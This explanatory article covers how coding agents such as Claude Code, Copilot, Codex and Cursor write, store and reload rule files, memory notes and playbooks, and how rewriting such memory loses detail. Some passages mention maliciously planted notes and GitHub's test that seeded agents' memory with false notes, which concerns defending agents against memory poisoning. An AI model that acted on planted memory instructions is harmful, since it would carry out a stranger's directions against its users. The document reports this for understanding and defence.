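# Rule files and playbooks that AI agents write for later sessions

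## What are agent-written rule files and playbooks, and where did they come from?

An AI agent is a language model with software tools that let it read files, run commands and make changes as well as answer questions. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot start each job with no memory of the previous one. People and agents therefore keep text files of rules, facts and lessons, which the agent loads before it starts work. Some of these files are short lists of commands typed by a programmer, while others are running records that agents write and revise themselves. The agent-written files raise harder questions, because one agent's mistake or passing remark can become a standing instruction for every later agent.

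### Why an agent forgets

A language model produces text using its numerical weights, which are set by training, and whatever text it has in view. Ordinary use does not change the weights. If an agent spends an afternoon finding out that a project's tests hang unless the database is running, that discovery exists only as words in the agent's *context window*, the text that the model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (short pieces of words). A *session* is one run of an agent, and the contents of the window are lost when it ends. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Addy Osmani repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no knowledge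 of the last shift. A larger window only delays the problem. Osmani points out that even a million tokens fill up on a long job, and that models get worse well before the window is full.

The *harness* carries knowledge from one session to the next. It is the software around the model that loads instructions, provides tools and runs checks. At the start of a session, the harness looks for files with agreed names in agreed places, copies their text into the context window, and passes it to the model along with the user's request. The model treats that text like any other. The model itself hasn't changed, so deleting a line from the file removes the lesson. The harness also loads any false lines the file contains. Harnesses can compensate for a model's habits too. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a harness to which its engineers added context resets, because Claude Sonnet 4.5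 tended to wrap up tasks early as its context window filled.

Text loaded into an agent's context influences the agent but doesn't bind it. Anthropic's manual page on Claude Code's memory, *How Claude remembers your project*, describes these files as context rather than enforced configuration. Blocking an action outright requires a hook, a small program that the harness runs before the agent uses a tool. The influence can still be large. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at two projects that added a rule asking for four-space indentation. In the project that used Claude Code, 61% of the relevant lines in the agent's commits (saved changes to the code) broke the rule before it was added, and 11% did afterwards. In the project that used Copilot, the share fell from 20% to 8%. Two projects can't establish that the rule caused the drops, since a newer model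 or an automatic formatter could have contributed, but both drops are in the expected direction.

### What the files look like

A *rule file* is a persistent text file of instructions that an agent loads at the start of a session, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md and kept in the project's top folder. For an invented project, the booking site of a small ferry company, it might read:

```
# AGENTS.md
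- Install with `npm ci`. Run the tests with `npm test`.
- Prices are whole cents. Never store them as decimals.
- Do not edit anything in `timetables/`. The port supplies it.
```

A *note* is a single entry that an agent writes to persistent memory for later sessions. Notes tend to be looser, and tied to the occasion that produced them:

```
14 March: tests hung until I started the local database.
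The user asked for smaller commits.
```

A *playbook* is a collection of strategies, lessons and warnings, and an agent, or a second model working beside it, revises it after each task or batch of tasks. In some designs every entry has an identifier and a tally of how it has fared:

```
[tests-07] Start the database before the booking tests.
           helpful: 6   harmful: 0
[dates-02] A sailing after midnight belongs to the previous
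           day's timetable.   helpful: 3   harmful: 1
```

A *skill* is a file of instructions for one kind of task. The harness at first shows the model only the skill's name and description, and loads the rest when a task calls for it:

```
name: add-sailing
description: Use when adding a new route or departure.
1. Copy the nearest existing route file.
2. Check the crossing time against the port's list.
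3. Run the timetable tests before committing.
```

The boundaries are loose enough that the lesson about the database could go in any of the four, and its location determines how many later sessions load it. Anthropic advises using CLAUDE.md only for facts that matter in every session, and moving multi-step procedures, or anything that concerns only one part of the code, into a skill or a rule that loads only for certain files.

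### From Reflexion to automatic memory

Two research systems from 2023 already used the main idea. In Reflexion, published by Noah Shinn and colleagues in March, an agent attempted a task, received feedback, and wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong. Its next attempt began with that reflection in the context window. The reflections were used to retry the same task rather than carried over to new ones. Voyager, published by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues in May, was an agent that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. It saved each working program to a library with a description, and retrieved the relevant ones for later, different tasks. Present-day skills work in much the same way, but with written instructions instead of or alongside code.

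Ordinary programmers came to the practice in a different way. In 2024, users of the code editor Cursor were putting project instructions in a file called `.cursorrules`, mostly to stop the model from repeating the same errors. Around the end of that year, users of Cline, a coding agent that runs inside an editor, began sharing instructions for the agent to keep a "memory bank", a folder of text files describing the project, the current work and the progress so far. The agent had to read these files at the start of a task and update them as it worked.

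Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025, with CLAUDE.md as its rule file. Anthropic's *Changelog* for 2 April 2025 lists a shortcut that saved any message beginning with "#" to memory, which made it easy to add a rule. AGENTS.md followed in August 2025 as a common format for rival products. The AGENTS.md website describes it as a README for agents, after the file that introduces a software project to human readers, and attributes it to joint work by the makers of Codex, Amp, Jules, Cursor and Factory. A foundation under the Linux Foundation now looks after it. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced skills, and that month the research paper *Agentic Context Engineering* gave the word "playbook" its present sense.

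Claude Code gained automatic memory in February 2026. The release notes for 26 February state that Claude "automatically saves useful context to auto-memory", without being asked. Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md since 18 September 2026, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), a census of popular GitHub projects. Among projects that adopted CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md between January and August 2025, 74% started with CLAUDE.md, compared with only 17% of those that have done so since May 2026.

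### How common they are, and what they contain

By AGENTS.md's own count, more than 60,000 open-source projects use the format. That figure links to a GitHub code search, which counts files, and one project may have many (OpenAI's main repository had 88), so the number of projects is probably lower. Zarzycki counted projects directly, using the 22,854 active GitHub repositories in thirteen programming languages that had at least 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity, on 16 October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in the top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars.

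Adoption is much higher in repositories where agents are known to work. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 repositories to which coding agents had submitted pull requests (proposed changes that a project can accept or refuse). It found instruction files in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half. The sample also includes Copilot's and Cursor's file formats.

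The files are mostly about getting the work done. The earliest survey, *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues, 2025), examined 253 CLAUDE.md files created in the first four months after Claude Code's release. It found instructions for building and running the program in 77.1% of them, details of how to write the code in 71.9%, a description of the architecture in 64.8%, and security in 8.7%. The larger *Agent READMEs* survey covered 2,303 files for three agents and classified a sample of 332 by hand. Testing was the most common topic, at 75.9%, while security and performance each appeared in under 15%. Shanto and colleagues surveyed 3,387 files and found lists of dos and don'ts in 81.2% on average across four formats, and security in 29.9%. The surveys drew on different projects, and the last one used a different list of categories, so their security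 figures can't be compared closely enough to show whether such advice has become more common.

The median file length was between 336 and 535 words in *Agent READMEs*, depending on the agent, and 818 words in the census, which joined a project's two files where both had content of their own. Zarzycki estimates that about half the statements in these files are rules and the rest are descriptions, commands and pointers to other documents. The most common specific rule, found in 49.7% of projects, is to verify work before declaring it done. Language models classified the statements, and a human reader agreed with them on a statement's broad subject less than half the time, so figures for particular topics are only rough. The reader and the models agreed more often, in 82 to 83% of cases, on whether a statement was a rule or a description.

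In the census, 74.0% of directives had no stated reason, and only 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence for any of their rules. A later agent or programmer can therefore usually see what to do, but not what went wrong to prompt the rule.

Projects that keep several files can also give their agents different instructions. Shanto and colleagues describe Dawarich, a location-history tracking app, whose AGENTS.md asks agents to check JavaScript formatting with one tool while its CLAUDE.md requires another. They compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic and found that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. No pair was flatly contradictory, and half of all the pairs concerned different parts of the code, where a difference may be deliberate.

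### How often they change

People update these files more often than most documentation. *Agent READMEs* found that between 59% and 67% of the files, depending on the agent, had changed in more than one commit. The median gap between changes was about a day for Claude Code and Codex files and about three days for Copilot's. Of 100 later commits that the researchers read, 92 changed instructions and 8 just tidied the files. The files grow because additions were far more common than deletions.

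In the census, 81.8% of instruction sets had at least one later edit. Shanto and colleagues seem to have found less editing, since 40.4% of the files in their maintenance sample had only a single recorded edit. But their records came from pull requests in one dataset, so they would have missed changes that programmers committed directly. The higher figures are the better guide for popular projects.

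*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners, who said they changed rules mainly to correct errors the AI had made, usually by adding a new prohibition.

### Whose words they are

All these surveys counted files regardless of who wrote them. A person may write the text, an agent may draft it for a person to approve, or an agent may write it alone, with nobody reading it before the next session loads it. The second case occurs when a programmer runs Claude Code's `/init` command, which inspects a project and produces a first CLAUDE.md, or when a maintainer accepts an agent's change to the file. Approval can range from a careful rewrite to a glance.

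The division between human-written and agent-written files is less clear in practice than in Anthropic's description, in which "you" write CLAUDE.md and Claude writes auto memory. *Agent READMEs* reproduces an AGENTS.md with an instruction for agents to update the file "whenever they learn something new about this project". In the census, 11.5% of instruction sets still had the opening line that `/init` produces, and four in five of the sets with some generator's signature had changed since they were generated.

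Public repositories rarely show which of the three happened. Git, which records a project's history, stores a name with each commit, but an agent working on a programmer's computer normally commits under the programmer's name. Some tools add a line marking the commit as AI-assisted. Zarzycki found that 17.7% of instruction sets began in a commit with such a mark and that 41.7% had at least one somewhere in their history. Both figures could be far too low as measures of AI involvement, because many tools leave no mark and 7.5% of projects with rules on commit messages prohibit crediting the AI. A mark is also weak evidence that an agent wrote a particular sentence, because it applies to the whole commit and a person may have dictated that sentence.

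*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of whether agents follow their rule files, analysed only commits with strong evidence of an agent's authorship, such as a bot account, and excluded those where it was only suspected. This establishes that agents wrote the code, but not who wrote the rule files.

The label "developer-written" needs the same caution. Shanto and colleagues use it for the files in their study, but the edits they analysed came from a dataset of pull requests submitted by coding agents, so agents probably wrote much of that text. All of these surveys also miss the clearest case of an agent writing alone, Claude Code's automatic memory, because it is stored on the user's machine, outside the repository.

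## How do coding agents write, store and reload their own notes?

Suppose a programmer at the ferry company asks an agent to rework the booking page, and it returns one commit that touches forty files. She asks for smaller commits because she can't review one that large, and the agent splits up the work. Whether next month's session also makes small commits depends on what the product did with her request. All three of the products discussed here would have used a language model to write the note, but Claude Code or GitHub Copilot might have saved it immediately, while Codex would have left the job to a background process.

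### From correction to note in Claude Code

A Claude Code user can choose where a correction goes. If she says "add this to CLAUDE.md", Claude edits the rule file. If she asks Claude to remember it, Claude saves a note to auto memory, a folder of text files outside the project. If she does neither, Claude may still save a note. According to Anthropic, Claude decides by judging whether the information would be useful in a future conversation. Anthropic advises users to add a line to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they find themselves typing the same correction as last session. Auto memory doesn't require repetition, so Claude can save a remark the user made only once.

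Claude gives each note one of four types. A `user` note covers the person's role, expertise and working preferences. A `feedback` note records corrections and approaches the user has confirmed. A `project` note covers deadlines, decisions and work in progress, and a `reference` note records where to find outside information, such as an issue tracker. Claude skips anything that it can work out from the code or that CLAUDE.md already covers. This avoids clutter, but auto memory fills up with statements that nobody can check against the code.

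For the remark about commits, Claude might write a file like this one (the content is invented, but the layout follows Anthropic's description):

```
feedback_commits.md
---
type: feedback
modified: 2026-11-03T16:20:00Z
---
Keep commits small. The user could not review a
forty-file commit on the booking page.
```

It would also add a line to an index called MEMORY.md, with the file's name and a summary such as "Commits: keep them small". Both files are stored in `~/.claude/projects/<project>/memory/` on the programmer's computer. Sessions anywhere in the same repository share them, but the files aren't copied to her other machines, to cloud sessions or to her colleagues.

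When a session starts, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of MEMORY.md, whichever comes first. It doesn't load the individual notes, which Claude opens later if it decides it needs them. So next month's session will probably start with the index line "keep them small" and may never load the sentence about forty files. Later sessions rely mostly on the index line, which has the least room to give a reason. Subagents, the helpers that Claude Code starts for part of a job, don't normally get even the index.

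Claude Code measures the index after each change. If the index is close to the limit, Claude gets a reminder to keep entries to one line, move detail elsewhere, and merge or drop stale entries. If it is over the limit, Claude gets an error with an instruction to rewrite the index, because the next session won't load anything past the limit. If Claude adds new lines at the bottom, the newest lessons are the first to be left out.

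| | CLAUDE.md | Auto memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A person, or Claude on request | Claude |
| Usual trigger | A repeated mistake or correction | Claude's judgement that the information will be useful |
| Where it sits | Usually the project folder, under version control | The user's computer |
| What loads at the start | The whole file, up to 4 MiB | The first 200 lines or 25KB of the index |
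| Who gets it | Everyone who works on the project | Only sessions on that computer |

Anthropic recommends keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines. Claude Code still loads a longer file in full, but Claude follows it less reliably.

### Why a loaded note does not bind the agent

Anthropic treats both CLAUDE.md and auto memory as context rather than enforced configuration because of how an agent acts. Claude Code passes the text of CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message, after the system prompt (the product's own standing instructions). The text can influence which command the model requests when it is ready to commit code, but the harness runs that command without checking it against the text. Anthropic therefore doesn't promise strict compliance, especially with vague instructions, and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules.

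Hooks and permission settings act on the request itself. A setting could easily enforce the ferry company's ban on editing `timetables/` by blocking that path, whatever Claude decides. "Smaller commits" is harder to enforce. A hook could refuse any commit of more than ten files, but it would also refuse a harmless renaming across thirty files and allow a nine-file change that nobody can follow. Corrections that require judgement have to stay as text, which is less reliable.

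### What removes a note

The programmer can open the notes with the `/memory` command and delete any of them, and Claude can edit or delete them in any session. The notes don't expire. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but not the memory files, so a note can outlast the only record of the conversation behind it. The `modified` line gives a later session the note's age, which is some help but doesn't establish whether the note is correct.

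Agents may not be very good at clearing out their own notes. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents built on Claude Code on a simulated island for thirty hours, with no assigned task and with text files as their only memory from one hour to the next. The files grew at a roughly steady rate, and the agents rarely deleted anything. One agent had recorded as fact that it could not place a certain rock, and discovered the error only when it happened to try again at a greater height. In a separate test, removing a false belief from an agent's memory improved its later performance. The island is very different from a booking site, and the agents kept these files in their own workspace rather than in Claude Code's auto memory. But no person intervened during the runs, so they show fairly clearly how agents manage notes by themselves.

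### Copilot's notes cite the code

Copilot's designers started from the problem of notes going out of date. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, published in January 2026, GitHub describes a tool that an agent calls when it finds something likely to matter in future tasks. The call stores a subject, a fact, citations to the lines of code that support the fact, and a reason for remembering it. In GitHub's example, Copilot's code-review agent is looking at an experienced developer's pull request, which updates the same version number in three files. The agent stores a note, shortened here:

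```
subject:   API version synchronization
fact:      the version must be the same in the client,
           the server and the documentation
citations: src/client/sdk/constants.ts, line 12
           server/routes/api.go, line 8
           docs/api-reference.md, line 37
reason:    a mismatch can break the integration or
           cause subtle bugs
```

At the start of a later session, Copilot puts the repository's most recent notes into the prompt. Before relying on a note, the agent opens the lines it cites in the branch (version of the code) it is working on. If a less experienced developer then submits a pull request that changes the version number only in the client, the review agent has the note, so it checks the other two places and suggests the missing updates.

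If the cited lines are gone or contradict the fact, the agent is instructed to store a corrected note. If the lines support the fact and the note is useful, the agent stores it again, which refreshes its date. The procedure has since changed slightly, and Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* describes a voting system in which the agent can upvote a note it has verified, or downvote an outdated one and store a replacement.

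GitHub considered a background service that would remove duplicates, settle conflicts and track abandoned branches, but judged it too complex and costly at its scale. Checking a note when an agent uses it takes only a few file reads. It also handles notes from unmerged pull requests, because GitHub expects those notes to have no effect unless the current code supports them.

Unused notes expire after 28 days, but the timer can reset if a note passes a check and is then used. This keeps the store small without manual cleanup. It would also delete a rule needed only once a year, such as how to load the ferry company's winter timetable, before its next use.

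In the version-number example, the citations show only that the three numbers agree today. The agent inferred from a single pull request that they must agree. If someone later changes one number and not the others, the code will contradict the note. Under the general procedure, that would be a reason to correct the note, but here it should be a reason to correct the pull request. The agent can't tell which one to correct by opening the three files, so the stated reason may be more useful than the citations.

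The check also depends on the model following an instruction in its context window. GitHub states in its current documentation that Copilot uses only validated facts, but in the January design the agent "is prompted to verify" each note before applying it. A model could skip that step or do it poorly.

### The test with false memories

GitHub's biggest worry was the effect of outdated, incorrect or maliciously planted notes. To test this, its engineers seeded repositories with notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that in every test case the agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and stored corrected notes, but it did not publish the number of cases. It also reports modest gains from memory in trials with developers.

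The test is good evidence that checking citations catches crude errors, but all the planted notes had the two faults that are easiest to find by opening a cited line. A harder test would use notes with real citations and a wrong conclusion. For example, an agent might note that the ferry site stores every price in whole cents and cite three files that do so, when a fourth file handles refunds in decimals. The citations would be accurate, so the agent would have to look beyond the three cited files to find the mistake.

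### Sharing notes between agents with different jobs

Copilot's code-review agent, cloud coding agent and command-line agent can all use the same repository notes. In GitHub's example, the review agent identifies how a project names and formats its log files. The coding agent later applies that format while building a new service, and the command-line agent uses it to find the right log when a developer is debugging. Sharing notes is useful because the review agent sees the project's conventions in the many changes it reviews, while an agent starting a new service has no files in that service to copy.

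Sharing notes between the coding agent and the review agent carries a risk that GitHub doesn't discuss. If both start from the same mistaken note, the review agent can approve an error it might otherwise have caught. And once the coding agent has followed a doubtful convention in a few new files, a later check of the note against the code may find nothing wrong, because those files support the convention.

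GitHub Copilot creates shared repository notes only in response to work by people with write access, and uses them only in that repository. Notes from one contributor's session can affect the work of everyone else there who has memory switched on.

### What checking citations cannot catch

The programmer's request for smaller commits is a preference rather than a fact about the code. Copilot had no separate place for such remarks until May 2026, when GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) announced personal notes, which cover things like commit style and tone and apply across all of a user's repositories. Eleven days later, the prompt that asks permission to save a note began to state whether it would be personal or visible to every contributor (GitHub, *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, 2026). If the request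 is saved as a personal note, it will apply even in the programmer's projects where nobody reviews commits, whereas saving it to the repository makes it an instruction to her colleagues' agents.

Copilot can't check a preference against code. It may store the user's words as the citation, and when the preference seems relevant, GitHub has Copilot use its "best judgment" to confirm that it still applies. A quotation can show that the user stated a preference, but it is much weaker evidence of how long they meant it to hold.

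If the programmer types "Leave the accessibility checks, just get the timetable out" two days before the summer season, an agent might reasonably record that she prefers shipping on time to accessibility checks, and cite her exact words. Nothing in the ferry company's code can confirm or refute that preference. An agent that checks the citation in July will find the quotation accurate, and if it acts on the note, the 28-day timer may start again. The deadline has passed by then, but a note like this can easily be applied beyond the situation it came from. Copilot's review agent ignores personal preferences, which limits the damage somewhat, but the agents that write the code do not ignore them.

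When a user tells Copilot to forget something, it downvotes the note where voting is available and directs her to the settings page, where she can delete it herself. Users can delete their own preferences there, and repository owners can delete shared facts for everyone. Administrators can also switch memory off for a repository, but this leaves the existing notes in storage.

### How Codex and Cursor do it

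OpenAI's *Memories* describes a Codex feature, off by default, that writes notes after the work is done. Once a conversation has been idle for a while, a model extracts anything useful from it, and a further step combines the results from many conversations. The request for smaller commits would therefore be rewritten twice after its session had finished. It might also never be saved, because Codex passes over short sessions and can skip the process when the user is close to a usage limit.

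Codex stores the resulting files on the user's computer, along with supporting evidence from the earlier conversations. Users can read them, but OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits to control what Codex remembers. One setting keeps conversations that used web search or other outside sources from feeding into memory, presumably to prevent text from a stranger's web page from becoming a lasting note. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agents and put Codex's memory system among the most elaborate. At the other extreme, Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program of about a hundred lines, lets the conversation grow.

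Cursor tried automatic notes and then withdrew them. Its earlier documentation describes a second model that processed the user's chats and extracted "memories", which the agent could also save itself. In November 2025, a reply to the forum post *Are my memories gone?* (2025) confirmed that Cursor had removed the feature on purpose and suggested exporting the contents to rule files. The agent can still write a rule file, but the documented method is for the user to run `/create-rule` and describe what she wants, and the agent then drafts the rule.

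Automatic learning returned in April 2026 in Bugbot, Cursor's code reviewer, with stricter requirements for new rules. Bugbot collects developers' downvotes, their replies to its comments, and problems it missed that human reviewers raised. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Bugbot turns these signals into candidate rules and tests them against incoming pull requests. A candidate affects reviews only once it has enough support, and Bugbot can disable it later if reactions turn negative. By the time of the announcement, more than 110,000 repositories had learning enabled, and it had produced more than 44,000 rules. This is about two rules for every five repositories, so most repositories probably had none.

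Developers' reactions can test things that citations can't, including priorities. If a team keeps dismissing Bugbot's comments about accessibility, that is evidence that the team doesn't want them. But the team may be wrong to dismiss them, and a reviewer that learns from downvotes could stop reporting real but tedious problems. People can edit or delete the learned rules, but only in Cursor's dashboard. One user complained on Cursor's forum, in *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, that this created a second set of rules with no version history, which could contradict the ones in the repository.

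### Whether users know what their agents have stored

OpenAI and Microsoft advise teams to keep important rules in files under version control. OpenAI recommends AGENTS.md or project documentation for anything that must always apply. Microsoft suggests verifying a useful local note, copying it into the project's documents through the normal review process, and then deleting the original so that the two copies can't become inconsistent.

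That advice works only if people read the files. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve developers who regularly use coding agents and went through their conversation logs, rule files and automatic notes with them. Eleven said that as their rule files grew, they rarely read them in full and couldn't confirm which rules the agent was following. All twelve wanted to see and edit the memory the agent was actually using.

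The researchers then built a tool in which the agent proposes notes and reports which ones it uses, while the developer edits them and sets their scope. They compared it with automatic memory and a hand-maintained file in an experiment with 132 people, who each worked on two projects over two sessions apiece. The group using the new tool did significantly better on the tasks. It also had the closest match, on average, between what people thought the agent remembered and what it did remember. People in this group spent more effort inspecting and changing notes but reported no extra workload. Zhang and colleagues attribute the closer match mainly to people knowing more accurately what was in memory. They call that analysis exploratory, and they were testing their own system.

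## Why does a playbook lose detail when an agent rewrites it whole?

In one design, a single document holds every lesson, and a model rewrites the whole document after each task. The new version replaces the old one, so later sessions lose anything the model cuts or fails to copy. Claude Code and Copilot instead store lessons as separate notes, so an agent can correct one without changing the rest.

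### How Dynamic Cheatsheet works

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, built a system of this kind for working through a series of problems. It repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a problem together with the current list of lessons, and writes a solution.
2. It judges the solution. It has no answer key, so it must decide for itself whether the approach worked.
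3. It writes a new version of the whole list, adding what it has learned, correcting or dropping old entries, and tightening the wording.
4. The new list goes into the context window with the next problem.

The paper describes this as two functions, a generator and a curator. In the experiments one model did both jobs, with different instructions for each:

```
answer     = Gen(problem, memory)
new memory = Cur(memory, problem, answer)
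```

Anything in the old memory is lost unless the curator writes it into the new one. A second version of the system updates the memory before answering, and also shows the curator the three most similar earlier problems, along with the model's answers to them.

In the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the second version of the method raised GPT-4o's success rate from 10% to 99%. Early on, the model wrote a short Python program that tried every combination, and it saved the program for reuse. With the same detailed instructions but an empty memory, it reached only 19%, so most of the gain came from the memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never settled on such a program, and its success rate went from 12% to 14%. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, Claude rose from 23% to 50%, but the instructions alone took it to 37%, so the memory accounts for about half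 of that gain, or four problems.

Suzgun and colleagues also noticed that language models are better at reading long texts than at writing them, and that the curator sometimes wrote a phrase like "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying the earlier lessons. The next session then has only that phrase, not the previous version that a human reader would look up.

Small losses also add up. If a lesson has a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has about a 55% chance of surviving sixty rewrites.

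### Brevity bias

Six months later, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, compared Dynamic Cheatsheet with their own system, ACE, which makes small edits to an itemised list. They named two ways revision can remove detail. In the first, *brevity bias*, repeated prompt revision tends to replace specific detail with short, general instructions.

Their main evidence is *The Prompt Alchemist* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of automatic prompt optimisation for writing software tests. An optimiser starts with a few prompts, scores the tests each one produces, keeps the best prompts, asks a model for new ones, and repeats. Gao and colleagues show four prompts from one such optimiser. All four begin "Create unit tests to" and then say, in slightly different words, that the tests should check whether the code works, without giving any detail about the project.

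The same errors also kept coming back. In one example, the model had to test a function that copies part of a time series. With both the starting prompt and the optimised one, it tried to copy an empty series, which the function rejects, and did not account for the resulting error. With GPT-3.5, tests from the best starting prompt ran 45.6% of the lines of code. The best of four existing optimisers raised that to 46.6%, and two of the others did slightly worse than the starting prompt.

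This is good evidence that repeated optimisation can settle on generic instructions, but weaker evidence that it shortens them. The starting prompts were already brief, and Gao and colleagues describe the fault as a lack of variety. Their remedy condenses lessons from failed tests into one-sentence rules, because long prompts can hurt performance, and adds facts about the surrounding code. With GPT-3.5 this raised coverage to 53.8%, and removing the facts about the code cut it to 44.2%. The generic prompts seem to have lacked specific information rather than length. All three models tested are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

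### Context collapse

*Context collapse* is the loss of accumulated content when a model rewrites a whole playbook. A single rewrite can destroy nearly all of a playbook that has been growing for dozens of rewrites. Brevity bias is a steady preference for shorter text, and it can affect every revision.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed this loss of detail when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. In this benchmark, an agent does everyday tasks, such as splitting a bill among roommates, by writing code that operates simulated apps. At step 60, the playbook contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the playbook, shortening it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. The agent's accuracy without a playbook was 63.7%.

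The rewrite discarded more than 99% of the text. Compared with having no playbook, the full version had raised the score by only three points, but the remaining 122 tokens lowered it by more than six. It isn't clear why. The remaining text may have contained vague advice that misled the agent, or chance may account for part of the difference.

This is a single case study, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the underlying model, Dynamic Cheatsheet still beat the no-playbook agent on AppWorld overall, by 51.9 to 42.4. Those scores average two measures over an easier and a harder set of tasks, whereas the 63.7% is one measure on the easier set. With GPT-5.1, tested only on the easier set, Dynamic Cheatsheet again scored higher, by 58.9 to 54.2, but with GPT-OSS-120B it scored 33.1 against 34.6 for no playbook. Rewriting the whole playbook can therefore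 be better on average than having no playbook, despite the risk of collapse.

A harness could catch a collapse like this fairly easily by comparing the lengths of the two versions and keeping the old one if the new one is far shorter, but gradual damage is harder to detect.

### Damage that builds up slowly

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, separated the effect of rewriting from the quality of the underlying experience. They chose 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve with no memory, each of which requires working out a rule from examples. They then had the model write lessons from the correct solutions. When it drew lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it could solve only 10 of the 19 by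 the tenth round. Both versions used the same correct solutions, so the repeated updating almost certainly caused the decline.

The result held up in ten repeats of the experiment with 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. The no-memory figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve without memory, but that can't explain the fall between the first pass and the tenth.

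Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify three causes. The model sometimes drew one lesson from puzzles that had little in common, and when it had seen only a narrow range of examples, its lessons fitted those examples too closely. It also dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. For example, a model tidying the ferry company's playbook could shorten "A sailing after midnight belongs to the previous day's timetable" to "Sailings belong to the previous day's timetable", which is wrong for most sailings. The next rewrite would start from the shortened version, with no sign that the rule had once covered only sailings after midnight.

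More capable models don't seem to be immune. The researchers gave four of them full control over their own memory, including the power to inspect, revise and delete it. All four improved and then declined:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

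Some decline from a best score is expected because the highest of many measurements is partly luck, so the comparison with no memory is more informative. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up scoring lower than they did with no memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 still scored eight points higher than it did with none.

### When a summary changes the meaning

A rewrite can also keep a lesson but change its meaning. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "I like mild spicy food". One summary turns this into "likes spicy food", a later one into "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but each step is plausible. The first summary drops "mild", which looks like a minor detail, and the model then writes the second without access to the original wording.

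The note stays about the same length, so a check for collapse would miss the change. A programmer's request for smaller commits could change in the same way, first to "small commits only" and then to "one file per commit", which she never asked for.

Lam and colleagues call this *semantic drift*. To measure it, they use a separate model to convert the current memory and a true record into lists of numbers, then subtract the similarity between the two lists from one. If each rewrite adds an error of at most *ε*, then *T* rewrites add at most *Tε*. If the agent corrects its memory against an unaltered log of the original conversations every *N* rewrites, errors can build up over at most *N* rewrites, so the total stays within about *Nε* however long the agent runs.

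Lam and colleagues' conclusion follows almost directly from their assumption that the correction works, which they leave to others to test. Their measure may also be too crude to separate the phrases in their own example, "mild spicy food" and "very spicy food", which share a topic and most of their words. The advice to keep the original words where no summary can overwrite them is still sensible.

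An agent is unlikely to notice this kind of error by itself. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 update a text memory each night from a day of conversations in which some messages had been corrupted. Passages from *Moby-Dick* did little harm because the model left them out as irrelevant. But it stored plausible wrong details as facts, even when another message contained the right answer. In those mixed cases, with 40% of all messages altered, the agent answered 40% of questions correctly, compared with 75% when the conversations were clean. Zou planted these errors, whereas the model itself introduces the errors in semantic drift, but a preference that has become slightly too strong is the same sort of plausible detail that the model stored in Zou's experiment.

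### Separate records and running summaries

If repeated summarising causes the damage, one solution is to summarise each episode separately and keep the summaries apart. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, a study from November 2026, tested this in automated research, where an agent makes dozens of scored attempts at the same problem. They used three models on ten machine-learning competitions and 50 exercises in speeding up code for graphics processors. The agent had room for 32,000 tokens, and the researchers compared three ways of fitting its past attempts into that space:

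| | Baseline | Compaction | Folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent has in view | The latest attempts in full | One running summary and the latest attempts | A short digest of each attempt, with selected ones reopened in full |
| Average change in results | – | +0.3% | +8.6% |
| Average context used | 18,400 tokens | 12,100 tokens | 12,100 tokens |
| Attempts that set a new best, after the first tenth of a run | 10.2% | 9.7% | 12.0% |

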